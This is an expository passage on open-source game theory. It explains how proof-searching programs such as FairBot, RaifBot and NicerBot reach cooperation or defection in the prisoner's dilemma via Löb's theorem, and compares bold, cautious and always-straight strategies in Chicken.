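If the other player's move would match whatever the agent chose, cooperating yields 2 more than defecting. If the other player's move is fixed, defecting yields 1 more. If the first case has probability q, the agent should cooperate when 2q > 1 − q, or when q is above 1/3. Both players benefit from this kind of link between their moves, so the advice to form useful links gives them compatible goals.

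The players still have to link their choices. If each tries to run the other's program before choosing, each run starts another and neither program ever finishes. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* describes a program called FairBot, which avoids this by searching for a proof that the other player will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

When FairBot meets a copy of itself, both cooperate because of Löb's theorem. If there were a proof that both cooperate, each would find it and cooperate, so the statement would be true. Löb's theorem then implies that such a proof exists. Like the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem, this proof leads to actions that make its conclusion true, but here that helps the agents. As long as its axioms are sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects.

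Mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium of the ordinary game, since either player would gain by defecting while the other kept cooperating. Two FairBots are stable because neither programmer can get that gain. If one programmer edits their FairBot to defect, the other FairBot no longer finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, so it defects too.

A link between two players doesn't guarantee that they use it well. A program called RaifBot defects only if it can prove that the other player will defect. Two RaifBots defect against each other, even though RaifBot seems more generous than FairBot. If there were a proof that both defect, each would find it and defect, and by Löb's theorem it follows that such a proof exists. The post suggests giving such programs a ranked list of outcomes, so that they look for the best prophecy they can jointly fulfil.

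Agents that use probabilities can also reach mutual cooperation. Demski's NicerBot cooperates with a probability slightly higher than the one it estimates for the other player. If two NicerBots estimate each other correctly, each would need a higher probability of cooperating than the other. This is impossible unless both probabilities are at the maximum of 1, so both cooperate every time.

Chicken is different because a link helps whichever driver the other adapts to. Suppose a driver's payoffs are:

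| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Driver swerves | 2 | 1 |
| Driver goes straight | 3 | 0 |

Suppose one driver has enough computing power to work out the other's move before choosing the best reply. The other driver knows this and goes straight without computing anything. The first driver predicts this, swerves and gets 1, while the other gets 3. The driver who computes is later in logical time, the informal ordering of computations, and would have done better if the other driver had adapted instead. A participant in the discussion of *Predictable Exploration* said more generally that an agent puts itself upstream of more things by thinking less before it decides.

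Refusing to compute is also risky. Suppose that if the first driver decides to go straight, the other driver foresees this and swerves with probability q, and otherwise goes straight. Going straight is worth 3q to the first driver. Swerving is worth 1, because the other driver goes straight whether or not they foresee it. The first driver should therefore go straight only if q is above 1/3. If both drivers think their own q is above 1/3, they both go straight and crash.

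Each driver would like the other's move to depend on its own, and its own move not to depend on the other's. They can't both succeed, so the advice about links can't tell them who should give way. Nor can they settle it by each proving what the other will do. Consider two programs that both make the best reply to any move they can prove, but do different things when they find no proof:

- The bold program swerves if it proves that the other driver goes straight. Otherwise it goes straight.
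- The cautious program goes straight if it proves that the other driver swerves. Otherwise it swerves.

Suppose both use the same sound axioms and search for as long as they need to. Two bold programs crash. If they could prove that they both go straight, they would both swerve, and the proof's conclusion would be false. Sound axioms can't prove anything false, so the programs find no proof and go straight. For the same reason, two cautious programs find no proof and both swerve. The post on open-source games describes a program for the prisoner's dilemma, ContrarianBot, that behaves like the cautious one and cooperates with its own copy but can't prove that it will.

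When a bold program meets a cautious one, the bold program swerves. If there were a proof that the bold program swerves and the cautious program goes straight, each would find the half it needs and act accordingly. By Löb's theorem, there is such a proof. Adding a program that always goes straight gives these payoffs for the program in each row:

| | Against bold | Against cautious | Against always straight |
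|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cautious | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Always straight | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The cautious program swerves by default, yet it never does worse than the bold one. Against a program that always goes straight, both swerve and get only 1, the bold program because it proves what its opponent will do and the cautious one by default. The always-straight program does badly only against its own copy, so a driver who expects mostly opponents that compute should choose it, while one who expects mostly opponents that don't should choose the cautious program.
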